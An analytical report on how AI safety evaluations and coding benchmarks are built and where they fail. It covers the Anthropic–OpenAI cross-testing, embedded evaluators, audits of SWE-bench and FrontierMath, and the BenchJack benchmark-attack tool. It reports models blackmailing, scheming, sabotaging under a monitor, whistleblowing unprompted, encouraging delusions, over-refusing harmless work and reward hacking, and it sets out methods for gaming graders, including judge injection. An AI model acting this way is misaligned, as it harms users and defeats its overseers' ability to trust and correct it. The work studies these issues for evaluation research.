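This was a loose form of redundant authorship by two organisations with separate staff, tools and models. Each company used evaluations it had already built, mostly with its own models in mind, rather than writing new tests for an agreed list of properties. The two sets therefore overlap only in places.

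### Six models under different conditions

Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two that reason at length before they answer, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also reported results for their own models, so each of the six has results from both companies.

Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models because the filters would have interrupted the tests. The testers also used the public programming interface, which lacks some of the instructions and filters in products such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not what an ordinary user could have got from them.

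The two companies sometimes tested the same model under different conditions. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, while Anthropic turned this off in its main tests. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only setup designed for Claude, where they had to write tool commands into the conversation instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Most often they claimed to be using a tool and then ended their turn without doing so, which a grader could easily mistake for a lie. Bowman and colleagues accept that these errors complicate the results on deception and self-preservation, but think they make little difference to the results on misuse and sycophancy.

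For some properties, only one lab wrote tests. Anthropic tested for sycophancy and found that every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a user who seemed to be having delusions. It usually did so only after the user had ignored its advice to get help for a few turns, so a test with a single question would miss the problem. OpenAI ran no sycophancy test in the exercise, so there are no results to compare, but it did say that Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour covered situations outside its own priorities. A second author can add this kind of coverage even when the two sets of results can't be compared.

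### Harmful requests

Three properties appear in both reports, at least in name.

| Property | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse; o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way most; the other four were mostly robust |
| Refusals | o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | Claude models declined up to 70% of factual questions; o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer |
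| Scheming | o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly |

OpenAI tested Anthropic's models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or putting it in the past tense. In Anthropic's tests, Claude played a user who asked for help with things like spyware, bombs or stolen identities over many turns, often after instructions that encouraged the tested model to comply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 frequently complied with undisguised requests.

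Both companies found these two models the easiest to misuse, and this is probably the best-supported result of the exercise. The companies' tasks, and the people who wrote them, were different enough for the agreement to count as evidence. Both used automated graders, which could have produced false agreement, but staff at both companies also read conversations, and OpenAI had already reported the weakness in earlier documents.

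Anthropic's results put o4-mini with the weaker models on misuse, while OpenAI found it robust. Differences between their tasks may explain the disagreement, since a model could recognise a coded request as an attack and still obey permissive instructions from whoever set the model up. Neither report tests this explanation, but someone could by running each company's tasks through the other's grader.

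Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak test, but after reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from errors by its grader. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria that apply equally to all applicants. The grader tended to miss refusals that tactfully redirected the user, and this affected the Claude models most.

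OpenAI's scoring rule magnifies such errors because it averages only the 10% of answers graded most harmful. Suppose a model resists all of 1,000 attempts and the grader wrongly marks 50 answers as completely harmful. The model's average over all attempts would be 0.95 out of 1. But the 100 lowest-scoring answers include all 50 errors, so the reported score would be 0.5.

Results also differed between AI test authors within one company. Anthropic ran a second auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose its own topics and made many short attempts instead of holding long conversations. The agent ran 50 investigations of each model. OpenAI's models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse, but o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

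### Refusals and scheming

The two companies measured different kinds of refusal, so their results don't conflict, even though o3 refused most in Anthropic's report and the Claude models refused most in OpenAI's. Anthropic looked for models that turned down harmless work because it sounded dangerous. In one conversation, o3 was playing a security engineer's assistant and refused even to review a requirements document. OpenAI asked factual questions, such as a person's date of birth, without letting the models search the web, and counted how often they declined to answer. Most of the time, they declined because they didn't know the answer.

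Whether declining to answer is good depends on the pass rule. On one of OpenAI's two sets of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right has the same ratio as one that answers all 100 and gets 50 right, but the second gives more than three times as many right answers and more than three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, but also complains that the Claude models' caution limits their usefulness. OpenAI chose the questions in that set to be difficult for ChatGPT, and every model does very well on them when it can search the web.

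OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and related risks, built 13 scenarios to test for scheming and ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, an agent can get access to a restricted tool only by promising never to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would lead to a much better outcome. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, so Anthropic's decision to turn reasoning off could have made its own model look better.

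Anthropic's blackmail scenario put o3 and o4-mini in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests. However, Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two reasoning models, and it uses such scenarios to show that a behaviour exists, not to rank models. Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. If the same is true of scheming, the reversal would not be surprising. In a third test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Here o4-mini did better than its general ability would predict, and o3 did worse. That matches OpenAI's order, but the test measures skill at sabotage, not willingness to attempt it.

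Each company had built many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario with Claude's known problems in mind. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions replayed conversations in which human testers had tried to trap particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did very well on these, slightly better than o3, but OpenAI points out that Claude may have other weaknesses that these conversations don't test. A test built this way is more likely to miss problems in the other company's model than to flag problems that aren't there. The scheming scenarios may be an exception, because OpenAI developed nearly all of them against its own smaller reasoning models and still found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

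One test of whether models follow their developer's instructions wrongly penalised all six models. The instruction was to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice, which the test counted as failure. Comparing the models' scores could not have revealed the mistake, because all six failed for the same sensible response. OpenAI's staff recognised it by reading the answers.

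### Claude as author, judge and subject

An AI system wrote much of Anthropic's side of the exercise. Staff supplied about 250 short instructions, and a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests turned them into conversations. This agent worked much like the auditor in Petri, which Anthropic released later that year. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, about 52,000 turns in total. Staff used Claude's summaries as well as their own reading of the conversations.

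The agent did not always write the test that staff had asked for. One instruction was meant to test whether a model would resist a change to its goals. The agent was supposed to pose as a partner in an investment firm and leave a file saying that the firm would reprogram its AI adviser the next day to favour risky, high-fee investments. In the conversation, the partner just asked the model to start following the new policy early. GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a cautious 68-year-old widow. Bowman and colleagues report this result under misuse, for which it is good evidence, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 protects its goals.

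The agent could also plant a temptation halfway through. In another conversation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, and executives wanted to favour luxury hotels over slums. The agent raised the possibility of alerting the public in its private planning, then added a list of press contacts to the output of a command. GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters on the list without being told to, but it might not have contacted the press without the list. Bowman and colleagues call the addition "somewhat gratuitous". A score for whistleblowing would not show how much of the behaviour came from the agent's hint.

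Anthropic published no scores for complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation because the agent often failed to set them up as intended and the judge often lost track of what the model's actions had led to. The highest-scoring conversations were mostly just convoluted.

Claude was an outside author for the tests of OpenAI's models, although the studies of correlated errors suggest that models from different developers can still share blind spots. When Claude Opus 4 was tested, closely related models wrote the scenarios and Opus 4 itself did the grading, so author, judge and subject probably shared many blind spots. Anthropic hid the models' names from the judge, but that would not remove a preference for answers like its own.

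Even if the judge favoured Claude, the results still showed problems with Anthropic's models. Opus 4 was more willing than o3 to help with misuse, was one of the two models most likely to encourage delusions, and was the most frequent whistleblower. Favouritism could still have made the gaps between Opus 4 and o3 look smaller than they were. Adding a second judge from another developer would have been an easy way to check for this, and Anthropic used several judges when it tested Petri.

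### What two competitors had to gain

Both companies warn against precise comparisons because they knew their own models better, made only small changes to their tools, and used only artificial scenarios. Some models' outputs also included comments that they seemed to be in a test. Bowman and colleagues are unsure how many problems their tests missed and how many of those they found would matter in real use. Their scores also depend on a "fairly arbitrary" choice of instructions, so only clear differences between models mean much.

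The two companies sell competing products, so each could gain by making the other's models look unsafe. Relations between them were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August because OpenAI had allegedly broken its terms of service. But each company's models were also being tested by the other, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

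The published results don't seem slanted against the other company or written to hide its models' faults. Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as its own models, and OpenAI corrected an apparent advantage its models had over Claude. However, each company chose which of its tests to run. Both reports also mention newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that had supposedly improved on some of the faults, but the other company had not tested them in the exercise.

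Neither company appears to have published a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected joint testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's overall testing, because it takes a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing evaluations for anyone to use would be easier to scale up.

### The pledges to let evaluators inside

The 2025 exercise covered only models that were already on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the underlying problem had arisen much earlier in development. Outsiders could find such problems only with an employee's access. Apollo has an interest here, since it was preparing to do this work itself.

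In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with this kind of access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six team members received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact information in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

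METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others have less, and those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent of the company they examine.

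OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

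Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

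Evaluators with more access also have more material to read. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Embedded evaluators may therefore depend on AI-written analysis as heavily as Anthropic's staff did in 2025.

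Transluce has the assignment closest to adversarial review of evaluations. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Mother Jones, Transluce will see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Transluce can find faults in the evaluations it receives, but OpenAI could withhold a weak one.

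## SWE-bench Verified: flaws that several human reviewers missed

In 2024, two years before it brought in Transluce, OpenAI tried to remove the flaws from a coding benchmark by having three software developers check every task. The tasks came from human programmers, not an AI system, but the review is an unusually well-documented example of what repeated human checking catches and misses.

### Three developers for each task

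SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each task starts from an issue, usually a user's report of a problem, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has no access to the tests that determine whether it has succeeded. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, to catch fixes that break something else.

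The project's own developers wrote the tests for the repair to check their own solution, so the tests can be unfair to anyone who solves the problem differently. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from the software library scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he had missed something. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

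Such tests make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models had reached a "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously, so rejecting correct work could lead to a model being rated less risky than it is.

OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for the reviewers. The reviewers may not have known the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code.

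Three reviewers labelled each task using the same written rubric. They judged whether the issue was too vague for a fair test and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They scored each question from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. They also estimated how long the issue would take to fix, and could report other serious faults in a free-text field.

OpenAI used the most severe of each task's three labels, so a single objection was enough to discard a task. This is the "any alarm" rule applied to reviewers, and OpenAI accepted that it would lose some good tasks. At least one reviewer objected to the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Altogether, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of tasks, which left about 540. To make the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, it kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and chose the rest at random.

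The review clearly removed many bad tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5–10% of the remaining tasks were flawed. It relied mainly on the three reviewers, and also on each project's maintainers having accepted the original repair. But maintainers decide whether a repair suits their project, not whether someone who had read only the issue could pass the repair's tests.

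### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

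The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that were not in the issue. For example, one issue was a request for a tool to read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed immediately.

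In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue had not requested. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The task described only one of the problems, but the tests covered all three, and models often made the requested repair and still failed. OpenAI does not describe the flaws in the other seven tasks, although in its summary it counts all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions.

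The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark and were chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. The Decoder, a news site, mistakenly reported it as the share of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Their tests accept o3's solutions but may also accept bad ones. Finding tests that are too lenient takes a different approach, such as trying to pass them without doing the work, as researchers who attacked SWE-bench's scoring did.

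The flawed tasks may explain much of the slowdown. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added to the project around version 4.1, so the model had probably learned about the actual fix in training.

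OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the tasks in training. The reviewers could not have prevented that exposure by reading the tasks more carefully.

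OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder points out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason, since leaked answers can inflate the scores of its rivals' models. But OpenAI was also criticising its own earlier work, and anyone can check the tasks it gives as examples.

### Why failures became a better guide

The 2024 reviewers could not have used models' failures to find flawed tasks in the same way. GPT-4o failed on 334 of the 500 tasks. Even if those included all 82 that OpenAI later found to be flawed, only about a quarter of its failures would have been on flawed tasks. Better models solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tasks make up a larger share of their failures. Of the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, three in five were flawed.

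Memorised answers make this guide less reliable. If a model has memorised the name `get_annotation`, it passes an unfair test, and the task no longer looks suspect. After that, the task would draw attention only if the model's success was unexpected.

Failures are also less useful for checking tests of behaviour. When a strong model can't repair a fault, a developer has reason to inspect the task. But if the same model never lies in the refund test, it may be honest, or the conversations may give it no reason to lie.

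### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs that models remembered the answers. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes SWE-bench Pro as a harder benchmark by the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. In July, after auditing the tasks, OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

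*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how OpenAI reached the estimate. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, inspecting the code, running the tests and studying why models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

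Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task. They reached their own judgment from the instructions, the tests and the original solution before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. For the categories of flaw that the agents had reported, the engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases.

Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages refer to the whole benchmark. They count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither group reviewed them, so the true figure could be higher if the filter missed many flaws.

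The true number of broken tasks could also be lower, because the best model evidently passed some tasks that reviewers called broken. It scored 80.3% on the 731 tasks, which is 587 passes. Of the tasks the agents called broken, about 30 were flawed mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other 170 had different flaws, mostly tests that were too strict or instructions that were vague or misleading. A model that failed all 170 could pass at most 561 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of them, or at least 36 using the engineers' figures. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

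Models can also cheat on a task that looks sound to a reader. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, had expert review from the start. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how expert mathematicians checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguities, rated its difficulty and made sure its answer was hard to guess. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20.

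In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were right, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. The announcement did not name the AI system or explain how Epoch AI had used it, so it is unclear whether models' failures helped locate the errors.

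A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 more removed, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI also corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, a slightly lower share (38%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model scored higher after the corrections, so the errors had made models look worse at mathematics than they were, but the ranking of models stayed similar.

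The second reviews in 2024 found errors in only 5% of problems. If the true rate was already 42%, the second reviewers noticed about one faulty problem in eight. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI later added problems and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. But a second review counts only the errors that the reviewer notices, so a low figure can mean either that a benchmark has few errors or that its errors are hard to see.

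### Why three reviewers were not enough

OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 flawed tasks survived three separate reviews, but it does not explain how. The reviewers may have been careless at different times, or the same flaws may have been hard for all of them to see.

Either explanation can fit the totals. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,699 original tasks were flawed. If each reviewer missed 45% of the flaws at random, all three would miss 0.45³, or about 9%, leaving 91 flawed tasks. If instead 900 of the flaws were obvious and 100 were subtle, and each reviewer missed 20% of the obvious ones and 95% of the subtle ones, 93 flawed tasks would remain, nearly all of them with subtle flaws.

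| Assumption | Flawed tasks left by three reviewers | Flawed tasks left by six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses 45% of all flaws at random | 91 | 8 |
| Each reviewer misses 20% of plain flaws and 95% of subtle ones | 93 | 74 |

Doubling the number of reviewers nearly solves the problem in the first case but does little in the second. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies here, with hard-to-see flaws in place of hard-to-process inputs. OpenAI has published the reviewers' individual labels, which could help show which case holds. Random carelessness would leave many tasks with objections from only one or two of the three reviewers, whereas in the second case plain flaws would usually draw objections from all three.

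Many of the flaws were probably subtle in this sense, because all the reviewers followed one rubric and shared its gaps. The rubric asked whether the tests rejected good solutions, but reviewers could report tests that accepted bad ones only in the free-text field. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro had an explicit category for tests that accept bad solutions, and chose it as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. However, a missing question can't explain why reviewers missed the `get_annotation` flaw, because the 2024 rubric asked about that kind of flaw.

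More likely, the reviewers missed the `get_annotation` problem because they judged the task mainly by reading it. Someone who sees the function's name in the tests can easily forget that the model doesn't know it. The problem is much harder to miss when dozens of sensible solutions all fail with the same error. Similarly, a mathematician who follows the author's solution to a problem may accept a wrong step that several people solving it from scratch would notice.

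The reviewers may also have had little incentive to search for obscure flaws. OpenAI describes training and feedback, but no reward for finding a flaw that others had missed. FrontierMath is a partial counterexample, since Epoch AI was already offering bounties for errors in 2024. But it had published only five sample problems by then, so few outsiders could have claimed a bounty.

The later audits don't show how much each of these causes mattered. In February 2026 OpenAI doubled the number of reviewers, directed them to tasks that o3 had failed, and added a second team to confirm the flaws, all at once. The SWE-bench Pro audit came closer to a fair comparison, because the engineers judged each task before they saw the automated analysis. OpenAI could publish how often the engineers changed their minds after seeing it.

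OpenAI does not report including tasks that were not under suspicion in either audit. Engineers who expect every task to have a flaw may find one too readily, and "not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks. Including tasks known to be sound would have shown how often the engineers raised false alarms.

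## BenchJack: an AI system that attacks the design of benchmarks

SWE-bench's reviewers gave opinions about its tasks, and other people had to check those opinions. An attack on a benchmark's scoring can give firmer evidence, because if a program that does none of the work gets full marks, the scoring is flawed, however good the tasks look.

In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the PhD student Hao Wang, tried this on eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group's attacking agent solved none of the tasks but scored at or very near 100% on six of the benchmarks. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of everyday work on a desktop computer. In May, the group published a larger study that applied BenchJack, a tool that automates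 such attacks, to ten benchmarks.

### Full marks for no work

The simplest attack is to submit empty answers. These should score zero, so any points they earn reveal a mistake in the grading. The Berkeley group advises benchmark makers to try this on every task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark on which an empty submission scored 0.645, although most of the nine benchmarks it examined did compare answers with correct values.

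BenchJack goes further and looks for the highest score it can get without doing the tasks. In many of its attacks, a script with prepared replies replaces the model under test. The script can't repair software or navigate a website, so its score doesn't measure ability. When such a script passes 500 software repair tasks, experts can hardly deny that something is wrong, whereas they may disagree about whether a task's instructions are too vague.

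This reasoning holds only if the script has no advantages that a real model would lack. BenchJack's instructions therefore require it to run the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent setup and without changing the benchmark beforehand. They also forbid using memorised answers, downloading files to cheat with, or relying on a mistake by the person running the test.

Two of the ten attacks seem to stretch these rules. MLE-bench tests agents on past machine-learning competitions, and the attack downloaded the public competition data to reconstruct the hidden answers. In WebArena, a test of web navigation, some tasks need a judge model or a particular web page to confirm success. The attack supplied a fake judge and a fake site, but a model under test would not normally control either one. Both benchmarks have real flaws, but a model under test might not match the attack's perfect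 score on WebArena.

### How BenchJack builds an attack

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three main stages. The Berkeley group used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent throughout the study.

The agent first maps the evaluation. It finds the code that runs and scores the tasks, where the answers are stored, and the environment where the model under test would work. It lists every task and traces every point where the model's output reaches the grader. In the refund test, for example, the judge reads the model's messages, so the model could try to influence the judge through them.

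Next, the agent scans for eight classes of flaw. It marks each class as present, absent or uncertain, cites the relevant lines of code, and records which tasks each flaw affects and how serious it is. Conventional code-scanning programs provide leads, but they raise some false alarms and miss some flaws.

Finally, the agent writes an attack and runs it. In a separate step, the agent checks that the attack followed the rules and lists only the tasks that it passed. Claude Code did this check too, so it was judging its own compliance.

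A flaw reported by the scan may not be real or usable, whereas a successful attack proves that there is at least one way to get an unearned score. BenchJack is instructed to produce a simple attack that works on as many tasks as possible, not to demonstrate every flaw, so the attacks do not confirm all the flaws in the study's total.

### Eight classes of design flaw

The group derived its eight classes from past cases of reward hacking.

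| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share files or an environment | In SWE-bench Verified, the agent's code runs alongside the tests that judge it |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the correct answers | NetArena's public code included 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code | Part of AgentBench did this with submitted answers |
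| Unprotected judge | A judge model may obey instructions hidden in an answer | WebArena inserted answers into the judge's instructions without marking them off |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right words | A WebArena reply could list many possible answers |
| Logic gaps | The grader skips a check or treats an error as success | FieldWorkArena checked that the agent had replied, but not what it said |
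| Trusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read scores from a folder open to the agent |
| Excess permissions | The agent has access that its task does not require | Several benchmarks gave agents full administrator rights |

The refund test's keyword search is an example of loose matching, and its uncleared folder exposes material the model shouldn't see. The test's diluted pass rule and narrow definition of deception fit none of the eight classes.

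### Why a few shared flaws matter most

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks, and its attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several unrelated types of task. The attack passed all 300 tasks in the database section and none of the other 603.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. If 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks each have a separate flaw that lets an attacker pass, exploiting all of them gives a score of 20%, but a single flaw in the code that grades every task can give 100%. OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified by studying tasks individually, while BenchJack passed all 500 by attacking the shared scoring process.

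Poor isolation accounted for relatively few of the reported flaws, but it was a main route of attack on four benchmarks. Trusting the agent's output was also a main route on four, including two of the same benchmarks. Logic gaps were more common, but the attacker usually had to exploit them case by case.

It makes sense to check the shared scoring code of an AI-written evaluation before reading its tasks, because one mistake in that code can invalidate every result. Someone who reads tasks one by one can easily overlook such a mistake, since the scoring code isn't part of any single task.

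### One round of repairs

The researchers then had Claude Code repair all ten benchmarks. When they repeated the original attacks, almost all failed. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the repairs had worked.

Next, the researchers let BenchJack look for new attacks on the repaired benchmarks. The share of tasks it could pass fell by more than half on only four of them.

| Benchmark | First attack | New attack after repairs |
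|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Many repairs blocked one form of an attack without removing the weakness behind it. In FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, the agent has full control of the environment where the grader later runs. The repairs were meant to remove anything suspicious the agent might have left there, but the new attacks got around them. A lasting repair would require redesigning the benchmark so that the grader runs somewhere the agent can't reach.

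According to the researchers, the best predictor of whether a repair lasted was whether the grader's data came from a process or environment separate from the agent's. Such separation may not be enough. In MLE-bench, the repair removed the private answers from the agent's environment, but the agent could still work out nearly all of them from public data.

On SWE-bench Pro, the new attack passed 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects (64%) and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. The attack relied on a feature of a Python testing tool that the other tasks do not use, so its failure on them is weak evidence that they are secure.

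Poolside, a company that develops coding models, had a similar experience with the same benchmark. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how Poolside staff removed the change histories that models had copied from, then found several further layers of shortcuts. They could not block the deepest layer by changing the benchmark alone.

### Three rounds and a score of zero

In an attack-and-repair loop, BenchJack finds a working attack, a second agent repairs the flaw, and BenchJack attacks again. The loop ends when BenchJack can't build another attack or when the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

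The researchers ran three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The first repairs had worked best on these four benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how the loop would perform on the other six.

A score of zero means only that this attacker found no more flaws. WebArena has 812 tasks, but they share scoring code, so one newly discovered flaw could make hundreds of them exploitable at once. The result is therefore closer to a few failed attempts than to 812 independent ones, which would let us be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%.

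The Berkeley group's own results show that a failed attack can mislead. About a quarter of OSWorld's tasks withstood the April attack, but BenchJack passed them all in May. In AgentBench, the first attack scored zero outside the database section. After the repairs, the new attack used a weakness that had been there all along to pass 135 tasks, all in the operating systems section, where the first attack had failed.

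The attacker's budget also matters. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar loop that may stop when the attacker fails to reach the target score within its allotted attempts, even though an attacker with more attempts might have found a flaw. Results can also go out of date. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a more capable agent may be able to exploit a feature that is harmless today.

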